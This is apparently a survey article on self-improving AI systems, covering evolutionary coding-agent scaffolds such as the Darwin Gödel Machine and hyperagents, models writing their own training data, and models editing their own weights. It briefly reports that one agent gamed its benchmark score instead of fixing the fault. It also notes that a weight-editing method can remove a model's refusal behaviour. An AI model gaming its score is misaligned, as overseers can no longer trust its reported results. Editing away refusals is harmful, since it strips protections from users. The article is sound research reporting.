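The original Gödel machine can easily prove that some changes are useful. For example, a rewrite that takes a second to carry out and doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher will almost certainly be worthwhile over a long lifetime, whatever the exact utilities are. But in 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass over some helpful changes because it can't prove that they would help.

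For an agent built on a language model, the obstacle to a proof is more practical. To prove that a coding agent would do better with a tool for running tests, an engineer would have to work out how a model with billions of weights will respond to the tool on bugs that nobody has seen yet. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another. It is much easier to add the tool and see whether the agent does better.

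### Tests instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and editing files. An archive holds this agent and its working descendants. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The search program picks a parent at random, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. An agent that scores 40% and has one child has a better chance than an agent that scores 50% and has nine. No agent's chance falls to zero.
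2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

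The main test was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must resolve real issues from open-source software projects. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted, up from 20% for the original. The run took about two weeks and required substantial fees for access to the model. Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might have made. The original agent could view or replace only whole files, while its descendants could view a few lines and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one.

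On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so about a third of the gain did not carry over. Choosing the best of many agents on a small set of tasks partly rewards luck, and the SWE-bench figure probably has the same bias.

OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, said in February 2026 that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that more than half of the 138 problems it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. Both agents in the comparison used the same model, so memorised answers alone probably don't explain the gain from 20% to 50%. But neither percentage is a good guide to how many real bugs the agents could fix.

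Zhang and colleagues ran two simpler versions to test which parts of the system mattered. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so improvements to its descendants never affected the editing. This version improved early and then slowed. The other had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, so one bad edit made later progress harder. The archive let the full system recover from bad edits. Two agents in the lineage of the final SWE-bench winner scored lower than their parents, but later descendants beat all earlier agents.

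The improvements also worked with models that the search had not used. The score rose from 19.0% for the original agent to 59.5% for the evolved one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 23.0% to 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. However, the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. In a side experiment, one agent gamed its score instead of fixing the fault the score was meant to detect.

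### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent good at coding tasks will also be good at editing itself. But according to *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), an agent's own score is a poor predictor of how well its descendants will do. Wenyi Wang and colleagues at KAUST in Saudi Arabia had addressed this problem in 2025 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by the record of the whole clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants.

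Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 3 each, while agent B passes 4 and its children pass 6 and 8. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B as a parent, even though A's own score is higher, because B's clade (B and its children) has passed 18 of 30 tests, or 60%, while A's has passed 12 of 30, or 40%.

These rates are uncertain because they come from so few tests. The machine therefore draws a random number for each clade from a probability distribution around its success rate, and breeds from the agent whose clade has the highest draw. The distribution is wider when there are fewer results, so a clade with one success in two tests will sometimes beat one with 60 in 100 and be explored further. The search also decides at each step whether to create a new agent or test an existing one on one more task, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mendel Gödel Machine*.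 It can therefore stop testing weak agents early.

The survey in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a theorem linking the clade measure to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Under certain assumptions, a program with access to the measure's true value could do everything a Gödel machine does. That value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so in practice the program has to estimate it from descendants it has already tested.

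The estimate still seems useful. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran both machines from the same starting agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3% in about 16 hours, and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% in about 43 hours.

### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions for turning test logs into a proposed feature. They designed these instructions for coding, and the agents could not change them. The system also relies on the fact that editing an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding is likely to get better at editing agents. There is no similar reason to expect an agent that gets better at writing poetry to get better at rewriting its own code.

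*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program, called a hyperagent, which can edit all of itself. The part that proposes changes starts out very simple. It receives the location of the program's code and past results, and it may change anything. The method still uses an archive, and in the main experiments the rule for choosing parents was still fixed.

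On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers then tried two tasks other than ordinary coding, running each method five times and reporting the median:

| Method | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
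| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning to use the right one. An existing reviewer agent designed by people is a fairer comparison. It scored 0.630, which is within the hyperagents' 95% confidence interval of 0.590 to 0.750.

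In reward design, the agent writes a reward function, and reinforcement learning uses it to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new reward function to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. A reward function that directly rewarded height scored 0.348. Hyperagents did slightly better because their reward functions nearly always taught the robot to jump, while those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often taught it only to stand tall.

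The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant on either task, but they matched it without anyone rewriting the improver for each new subject.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether what the improver had learned carried over to a new task. They took hyperagents from the paper-review and robot experiments and had them improve an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver could produce up to 50 new grading agents but could not change itself, and its score was the gain of the best grader over the starting one. The original improver had a median gain of zero. Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine achieved little, while those from the hyperagents produced large gains. In a further experiment, nearly all of the benefit came from the improver, not the accompanying task-solving code.

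The evolved improvers had added tools that would be useful in almost any subject, such as a memory that lasts between rounds and a record of how each version performed. But the starting grader again scored zero because of its answer format, so an improver that had already learned to fix formatting would have had a large advantage. A test with a working starting grader would show more clearly how much else had transferred.

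### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

All of these systems depend on a fixed evaluator. Once agents pass most of a benchmark's tasks, their scores no longer distinguish them well. A long search also gives agents more chances to exploit flaws in the benchmark. Many kinds of work, such as writing a research paper, have no benchmark.

Schmidhuber's machine could change its own utility function, but only after proving that the new one was better by the old one's standard. Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine uses a looser rule based on tests. It evolves evaluators alongside the agents and divides the search into periods. Within each period, one fixed evaluator scores all the agents, while the program tests rival evaluators on a separate set of examples with known answers, such as proofs graded by human experts. At the end of the period, the best rival replaces the current evaluator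 if it does better on that set. The program then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

The known answers limit how far the evaluators can drift. If each evaluator's measured accuracy is within 3 points of its true accuracy, a rival that scores at least as well as the current evaluator can be at most 6 points worse in reality. That would happen if the test overrated the rival by 3 points and underrated the current evaluator by 3. Larger sets of graded examples reduce this risk, but people have to grade them.

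On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the agents had to pass tests and also satisfy an evolving code reviewer. The reviewer's known answers were patches that software projects had accepted or rejected. Iacob and colleagues compared this with a search that combined hyperagents and the Huxley-Gödel Machine but used only the fixed tests. Both searches used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its high reasoning setting for editing the agents and at its low setting for the coding tasks. The researchers then tried the winning agents on the tasks at higher settings too. The table gives the percentage of unseen tasks solved:

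| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Medium | 76.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| High | 83.0 | 82.1 | 85.7 |

The two searches performed about equally well at first, but the one with the fixed evaluator then stopped finding better agents, while the other kept improving. One reason may be that the coder and the reviewer shared much of their code. In the DeepSWE search, 83% of the accepted edits changed parts that both used, so an edit that improved the reviewer could also help the coder.

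The evidence is weaker for work without a benchmark. Iacob and colleagues evolved agents that write research papers, with evolving reviewers as their only judges. A separate panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the resulting papers, versus 21.8% for the baseline. No humans reviewed the papers, so the agents may have partly learned to write what AI reviewers accept.

The researchers had already found one such bias in the evolving reviewers, which were too lenient towards papers written by AI. To correct it, they collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted. They rewarded later reviewers for rejecting these papers, while still scoring those reviewers on human papers. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with both kinds of paper. However, the method treats every acceptance in the collection as a mistake, and some of the papers may have deserved to pass.

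### Searching without task scores

Ren and colleagues tried removing task scores from the search altogether. In each round of their system, ELITE, a language model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements. It implements each one in a separate copy of that agent, then reads all the working versions and writes one new agent that combines the compatible changes. Automatic checks confirm that the new agent runs and can use its tools, but nothing measures how well it codes.

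In the comparison on SWE-bench Pro, with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. It came within three points of the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, although both had used those same 60 tasks to guide their searches. It also cost about $8, compared with $45 and $30. On benchmarks that none of the three had used, only ELITE made a clear gain:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
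|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The two machines that used scores had mostly learned to do well on the 60 tasks. The same thing happened when Ren and colleagues changed ELITE to keep the highest-scoring of the seven versions. ELITE's SWE-bench Pro score rose to 91.7%, but its scores on the other two benchmarks fell. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had transferred better, perhaps because its starting agent did so badly that almost any repair helped everywhere.

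Without the automatic checks, ELITE's average score across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, about ten points below the starting agent's.

In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), an agent learned from records of its own earlier attempts to improve itself. It received no coding tasks during the search, but it could run its own checks on its changes. Two lines of agents developed side by side and read each other's records. One looked for missing abilities, and the other for better ways to recover from failure.

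After ten rounds, the two agents' average score was higher than the starting agent's in all six combinations of model family and benchmark, but the gains were uneven. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, one agent that used GPT-5.6 models improved from 43.8% to 55.1%, while the other reached only 44.9%. One DeepSeek agent got slightly worse on a benchmark with several programming languages. With higher limits on reasoning and running time, an agent from a search that cost $4.03 solved 82.0% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, matching OpenAI's Codex, the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison using the same model.

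SelfSearch started from a modified version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's original agent. In its first two rounds with GPT-5.6, it added tools for replacing an exact passage and viewing selected lines, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had done with the help of thousands of test results. A language model can evidently find such weaknesses in an agent's tools just by reading the code or using them. In the last few rounds, most changes were to tools for reading the agent's own records. These changes make self-improvement easier but may not help much with fixing a user's bug.

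### Does each round make the next more productive?

None of these studies shows that improvements compound from one round to the next. The closest evidence comes from the transfer test for hyperagents, in which an early improver and later ones each got 50 attempts at the same task. The later ones achieved more, so the improver had itself improved. To show compounding, researchers would have to repeat the test with improvers from many successive rounds and find that the gains kept growing. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

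To test whether an evolving improver helps, Yang and colleagues ran a version of SelfSearch in which the original agent made all the edits. On SWE-bench Verified with DeepSeek, the full method averaged 86.7% and the fixed-improver version averaged 83.8%. With GPT-5.6, the averages were 76.2% and 74.6%. These differences amount to two to four tasks out of 120 and could easily be due to chance.

In one ELITE run, the first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four added a net 5 points, with two declines. Five of the ten rounds produced no usable agent. Six of the seven versions that ELITE drew on for the first accepted change scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own, so the starting agent probably had a few obvious faults that were easy to fix.

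ELITE improved more gradually when it started from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, and used Claude Opus 5.5. The first accepted change gained one task out of 60, the next two gained four, and the last three gained two. The run continued to improve after the first step, but its gains did not keep growing.

### The same model, better used

Every system here changes only the scaffold and not the language model's weights, but this can still improve performance substantially. Liu and colleagues raised the Polyglot score of a Qwen model with 35 billion weights from 50.8% to 93.3% by evolving its scaffold. Their method compares an agent's failures on several tasks, or the attempts of different agents at the same task, before deciding what to edit.

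A population of agents with identical weights can also solve more tasks than its best member. In one search with 60 tasks, examined in *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou et al., 2026), the best agent failed nine tasks that at least one other agent solved. Some of these successes may have been luck, as can happen when a model gets 16 attempts at a problem. But when the researchers used the whole population's records to guide each edit, the best agents improved and the gap between the best agent and the population shrank by 30% on SWE-bench Verified.

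A better scaffold helps less when the model already does well with an ordinary one. In the DeepSWE results, the scaffold evolved with a changing evaluator beat the standard one by 13.3 points at the low reasoning setting, but by only 2.7 at the high setting. Rewriting the scaffold also cannot give the model an ability that no prompt or tool can supply. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests letting agents rewrite the code that trains the model, but leaves this for later work because training is expensive.

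## Language models that change their own weights

A language model can gain some abilities only if its weights change. Fine-tuning can change them in minutes, but it often makes the model worse at something it could already do. Since 2025, researchers have had models do more of the updating themselves. Models have written their own training data, moved recent learning into slower-changing weights, and edited individual weights directly.

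### Why new learning overwrites old

Training on a new task can cause catastrophic forgetting even when the network has the capacity for both the old and new tasks. Suppose a model has two weights and answers w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights are 1, so it correctly answers 2 to question A, whose input is (1, 1). A developer then trains it to answer 3 to question B, whose input is (1, 0). Only w₁ affects the answer to B, so gradient descent raises w₁ to 3, and the answer to A becomes 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would answer both questions correctly, but training on B alone doesn't change w₂.

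The table shows what three common remedies do in this example. The penalty in the third row is the squared distance the weights have moved, which is added to the squared error on B.

| How the model learns B | Final weights | Answer to A (correct: 2) | Answer to B (correct: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on B alone | 3 and 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Replaying A during training | 3 and −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Penalising movement | 2 and 1 | 3 | 2 |
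| Adding a weight of 2 that only B uses | 1, 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 |

Replay mixes old training examples in with the new ones. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues showed that language models trained this way on a second large dataset performed about as well as models trained from scratch on both datasets. Replay requires the old data, which someone fine-tuning a downloaded model usually doesn't have.

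Limiting how far the weights move doesn't require old data, but in the example it leaves both answers wrong by 1. Limiting the direction they move in would work better. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount never changes the answer to A, so a model restricted to that direction would reach 3 and −1. In a large network, it is hard to find directions that don't change the model's other answers. LoRA is a cruder limit. It freezes the original weights and trains only a correction to them, which is low-rank like EGGROLL's perturbations. Dan Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that models fine-tuned with LoRA on code and maths learned less than fully fine-tuned ones but also forgot less.

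Adding parameters protects the old weights completely, as long as the network can detect when to use the new ones. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tested a related method on a model with a large bank of memory slots. For each new fact, they updated only the slots that the model used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. After the model learned new facts, its score on a set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning.

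A model can also learn from its own outputs. If the old examples are gone, a developer can ask the original model question A, record its answer and replay that. Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own answers more likely instead of training it to imitate someone else's. In 2025, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal at MIT found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitation for the same gain on a new task. This is consistent with GRPO's stable scores in the comparisons with evolution strategies.

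Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that networks trained on a long series of tasks, such as telling two kinds of photograph apart, gradually got worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than shallow networks. One cause is units that stop responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever the sum of its inputs is negative. If training makes that sum negative for every example, small changes to the unit's weights have no effect, so its gradient is zero and it cannot recover. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks learning by continually resetting a few of the least useful units to random values. Their networks were far smaller than today's language models, so the results don't show how soon a language model would have the same problem.

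### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) present SEAL, a system that trains a language model to write notes for its own fine-tuning. They call the notes a self-edit. The system applies the idea that students often learn more from writing notes than from rereading a textbook. For a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932 after eight years of construction, a useful note might be that work began in about 1924.

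For each passage, SEAL works as follows:

1. The model reads the passage and writes five different sets of notes.
2. The inner loop fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on the passage and each set, using LoRA.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The outer loop fine-tunes the original model to write notes like those that produced the best copy.

The outer loop is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The researchers also tried GRPO and PPO, but training with them was unstable. As with MAML, the inner loop's changes do not last, so the model learns how to write notes from the outer loop but does not retain the facts in the practice passages.

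The researchers tested SEAL with a Qwen model of 7 billion weights and passages from SQuAD, a standard set of reading-comprehension questions. The model could understand these passages when they were in its prompt, so the researchers tested whether fine-tuning could make it remember them. It learned one passage at a time in one version of the test and 200 together in the other. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly without the passage in the prompt.

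| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0 | 43.8 |

After two rounds of the outer loop, the small model's notes worked slightly better for it than notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model. Further rounds brought diminishing returns. With 200 passages, most of the gain came from having notes at all, since the untrained model's notes raised the score by 8.3 points and the outer loop added another 2.8.

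Fine-tuning on the passage alone barely helped, and a later experiment suggests why. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models on invented facts. Models trained on a bare statement of a fact learned to recite it but were much worse at using it to answer questions. Training on varied restatements cut the difference between reciting and using a fact from 27.4 points to 5.4.

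SEAL also learned to choose training settings for ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The model, a Llama with 1 billion weights, chose whether to create extra examples by rotating or flipping the grids, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before the outer loop. With only the examples in its prompt, the model solved none of the puzzles.

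The puzzle test used only eight puzzles with five attempts each, so the rise was from 8 correct attempts to 29 out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also selected puzzles that the model could solve with suitable training, and it solved all of them with settings designed by people. A follow-up on the reading task, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), let a Qwen3 model write its own instructions for what the notes should contain. The results approached but did not beat those of the best human-written instructions.

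SEAL is slow because it has to fine-tune and test a model to score each set of notes, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of 50 passages with five sets each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another. By contrast, a program can score an answer to a maths problem just by comparing it with the correct one.

To test forgetting, Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn a series of passages and keep every change. After each passage, they tested it on all the earlier ones. Its scores on those gradually declined but did not collapse. SEAL had no protection against forgetting apart from LoRA's limit on what could change. The researchers suggest penalising notes that lower earlier scores, or restricting weight updates to directions that leave old answers unchanged.

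SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage it trains on, and most documents don't include them. The researchers suggest having the model write the questions while the passage is still in its prompt. SEAL could then train on ordinary text, but if the model misread a passage, its questions could lead SEAL to reward notes that repeated the mistake.

### Nested Learning: weights that update at different speeds

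Google researchers have instead tried to build continual learning into the network. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current language models to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but cannot form new long-term memories. A transformer's attention layers respond to every new token, but lose everything when the context ends. Its feedforward layers, which hold much of what it learned in training, never change after release.

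Nested Learning adds speeds between these two extremes. It replaces the usual feedforward layers with a chain of blocks. Block i has weights θᵢ and updates them once every Cᵢ inputs:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − Σ ηₜ∇L(θᵢ; xₜ)

The sum covers the last Cᵢ inputs xₜ, L is the loss, and ηₜ sets the step size. If three blocks have C = 10, 100 and 1,000, over 1,000 inputs the fastest block changes 100 times and the slowest changes once. The fastest block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. The slowest block's single update draws on all 1,000 inputs, so one odd sentence has less influence on it. According to Behrouz and colleagues, a fast block can partly recover lost knowledge from a slower one.

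The researchers also describe optimisers as a form of memory, since the running averages in Adam summarise recent gradients. They designed a version of Muon that keeps several such averages, each changing at its own speed. Their main model, Hope, combines the chain of memory blocks with a module that learns its own update rule.

The researchers tested Hope on learning new languages, learning new categories in stages, answering questions about unfamiliar documents and finding information in very long texts. They also ran ordinary language-modelling and reasoning tests. They call the results "promising". Although Hope modifies itself while running, people wrote the equations that govern the changes and chose the loss, the number of blocks and how often each block updates.

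### Sleep: moving memories into new parameters

Updating blocks at different speeds delays forgetting but does not prevent it. In the three-block example, all the blocks update together at every thousandth input, because 1,000 is a multiple of both 10 and 100. Those updates could then overwrite any knowledge that exists only in those blocks.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds periods when the model receives little or no new input and reorganises what it has learned. The first stage, consolidation, activates unused parameters in a slower block and trains them to reproduce knowledge from a faster one. It also deactivates some of the faster block's parameters. The slower block's older parameters stay stable, much as the first two weights did when question B got its own weight.

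Consolidation uses distillation, a training method in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Developers usually distil a large model into a smaller one that takes less compute to run. Here, the teacher is the model before the new parameters become active, and the student is the larger model that includes them. The teacher generates some text, and the student is given part of it to continue. The student gets a higher reward the closer its continuation is to the teacher's.

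In the second stage, called dreaming, the model generates its own practice material, with an emphasis on what it has recently learned. Reinforcement learning trains it to produce useful material. Dreaming also uses a mixture of experts, a network with many specialised parts that normally runs only a few of them for each token. During dreaming, the model chooses some of these parts at random to combine knowledge it usually keeps separate.

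The researchers tested whether sleep helps a model learn facts, learn from a few examples, understand long texts and learn a series of tasks. They conclude that both the added parameters and the repeated distillation help. They describe dreaming as self-improvement "without human supervision", but people designed both stages and their rewards.

### Editing a small model by hand

SEAL and Google's systems change weights by training. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post describing how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly edited the weights of much smaller models. Hindustan Times compares ordinary training to natural selection and Astra's edits to genetic engineering. The newspaper reports that Astra determined from one network's weights that it played the video game Pong, and wrote the weights of another so that it could play Go.

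Astra's most striking edit was to a small reasoning model that often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the Rio Times' automated newsroom, reports that Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Such a small edit could have this effect because it only had to remove a fault that kept the model from finishing its answers, not teach the model mathematics. Astra could not improve Gemma 3 270M, a tiny Google model that rarely repeats itself.

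Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It then reduced what two layers wrote in that direction. For a weight matrix W and a direction u of length 1, an edit of this kind is:

W ← W − αuuᵀW

If a layer's output is (10, 4), u is (1, 0) and α is 0.05, the output becomes (9.5, 4). The edit reduces the output's component along u by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged.

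Andy Arditi and colleagues had already used this operation in 2024 to remove a single direction that controlled whether a language model refused harmful requests. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who did not take part in the MIT work, told Hindustan Times that Astra could probably make its edits only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people. The edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, so the work does not show that Astra could find a fault in a model of its own size.

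### A model that edits itself

Later the same month, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model could edit its own weights and become more accurate. They used Qwen3.5, a family of open models, and got their best results with the 27-billion-weight version. The Rio Times found no independent replication and notes that the paper has not yet passed peer review.

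In each session, the model received graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python workspace for reading and changing its weights. The software blocked it from using gradients or optimisers. The model could run itself up to 20 times to inspect its hidden states or compare the edited and original versions on the same problems with the same random seeds. This resembles AlphaEvolve, except that the model edits its own weights instead of program code.

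Most of the model's errors were unfinished answers. On 256 practice problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens, it got 61.7% right and ran out of tokens on 35.2%. Only about 3% of its answers were finished but wrong, so almost any gain had to come from finishing more answers. In one case the model repeated the same sentence 549 times.

In one early session, the model compared its hidden states in finished and unfinished answers. It first edited late layers, where the two differed most, but its tests showed that this hurt performance. It then tried layer 8, estimated the direction between the hidden states of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and removed 5% of that direction from two matrices. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small but statistically significant gain. The researchers had supplied a ready-made function for removing a direction, and the model chose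 where and how to apply it.

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested the edit on reserved practice problems that the model couldn't see. The model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it. Of the first eight sessions under this system, three produced a submitted edit:

| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems (points) | Gain on new problems (points) |
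|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Reduced one direction in layer 63 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 8 | Raised the same timing setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The gain from session 1 could easily be due to chance, but the other two gains are clear. In three of the remaining sessions the model kept no edit, and in two it withdrew its edit after a gain of only 0.2 points on the reserved problems. Two sessions under an earlier version of the system also produced nothing.

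The gains do not accumulate, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions, from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. But the software tested each edit against the original model, not against the version it would replace. If the edit from session 8 had come first, the edit from session 2 would have replaced it and lowered the accuracy from 63.8% to 61.3%. Three different scores in random order would be ascending one time in six, so the steady rise is weak evidence that the process improves with repetition.

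The reserved problems were also a poor guide to which edit was best. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 had the same gain on these problems, although one turned out almost useless and the other was the best of the three. One possible reason is that answers to the reserved problems were limited to 4,096 tokens, while the final test allowed 16,384.

The edited model never ran a later session, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a model that improves itself gets better at the next edit. Fan and colleagues suggest this as a further step.

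### What smaller models did, and a test with deliberate damage

Fan and colleagues gave three smaller Qwen3.5 models the same task and tools. The 2-billion-weight model described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights", wrote code that failed nine times out of ten, and made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model tested edits 17 times, and each time the edited version failed every problem. It still kept adding changes and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model added random noise to its last layers and submitted the result. Its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

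The researchers conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger, but they have only one complete session for each smaller model. The comparison is also uneven because the largest model succeeded only in sessions with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which allowed more tests in the same time, and the smaller models had no such session. In the session with the same limit as theirs, the largest model withdrew its edit. It did respond more sensibly to failed tests, but none of the four models improved itself when all had the same token limit.

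When an edit to an undamaged model fails, it's hard to know whether the editor missed the fault or the fault had no simple fix. To tell these cases apart, the researchers damaged copies of the models by replacing eight rows of one weight matrix with strong random noise. The damaged copy of the largest model got no new problems right. The researchers then had the undamaged model try to repair the damaged copy, telling it only that some values were corrupt.

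The model measured the matrices in the damaged copy and found one with a weight 1,397 times the typical size. It capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%, so the changes to the other 19 lowered accuracy by 22 points. The model's repair also restored 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks, although the model had tested it only on text.

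The smaller models repaired nothing, so the task was not trivial. But the damage was unusually easy to see in the weights, because the researchers used stronger noise after weaker noise barely affected the model's answers. A fault that training spreads thinly over many layers would not stand out like this.

### Where the score comes from and what is lost

SEAL and the self-editing Qwen model both depend on answers from outside the model. SEAL uses answers to questions about each passage, and Qwen uses solutions to practice maths problems. Google's consolidation stage needs no such answers because it rewards the larger model for imitating an earlier version of itself. It could therefore use material that nobody has checked for correctness, but it has no independent way to detect a mistake. If the model accepted a user's false claim that a medicine was safe for children, consolidation that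 worked as intended would move the error into long-term memory.

The methods also have different known drawbacks. With SEAL, the model gradually forgets earlier passages. Google's sleep method protects old parameters by activating unused ones. Once those run out, the developer would have to enlarge the model, making it more expensive to run, or let it overwrite old knowledge. The self-edited Qwen's reported gains are all in mathematics, so it is unclear whether the edits harmed its other abilities.

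A direct edit is at least easy to reverse. To undo the one from session 8, a developer would subtract 0.5 from the same setting in 48 layers. Fan and colleagues compare such edits to changes in a software project, which programmers can inspect and undo. But a developer who can read an edit may still not know its effects. The operation that stops a model repeating itself can also stop it refusing harmful requests, and a maths test would not reveal that second effect.

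Fan and colleagues therefore want developers to evaluate every self-edited model for safety as well as accuracy, and a person to approve it before use. They also imagine models that rewrite themselves between tasks, and robots that do so between attempts at a job. These aims conflict because a model that changes several times a day would need a safety evaluation and human approval each time.

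## Cursor's Composer: a deployed model retrained every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains two of its models on how programmers respond to their output. It has released new weights for the larger one, Composer, as often as every five hours. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that deployed models don't learn from use, although each checkpoint doesn't change until the next one replaces it.

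### Tab: learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs every time someone types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Sometimes the code written so far doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next, and the best output is no suggestion.

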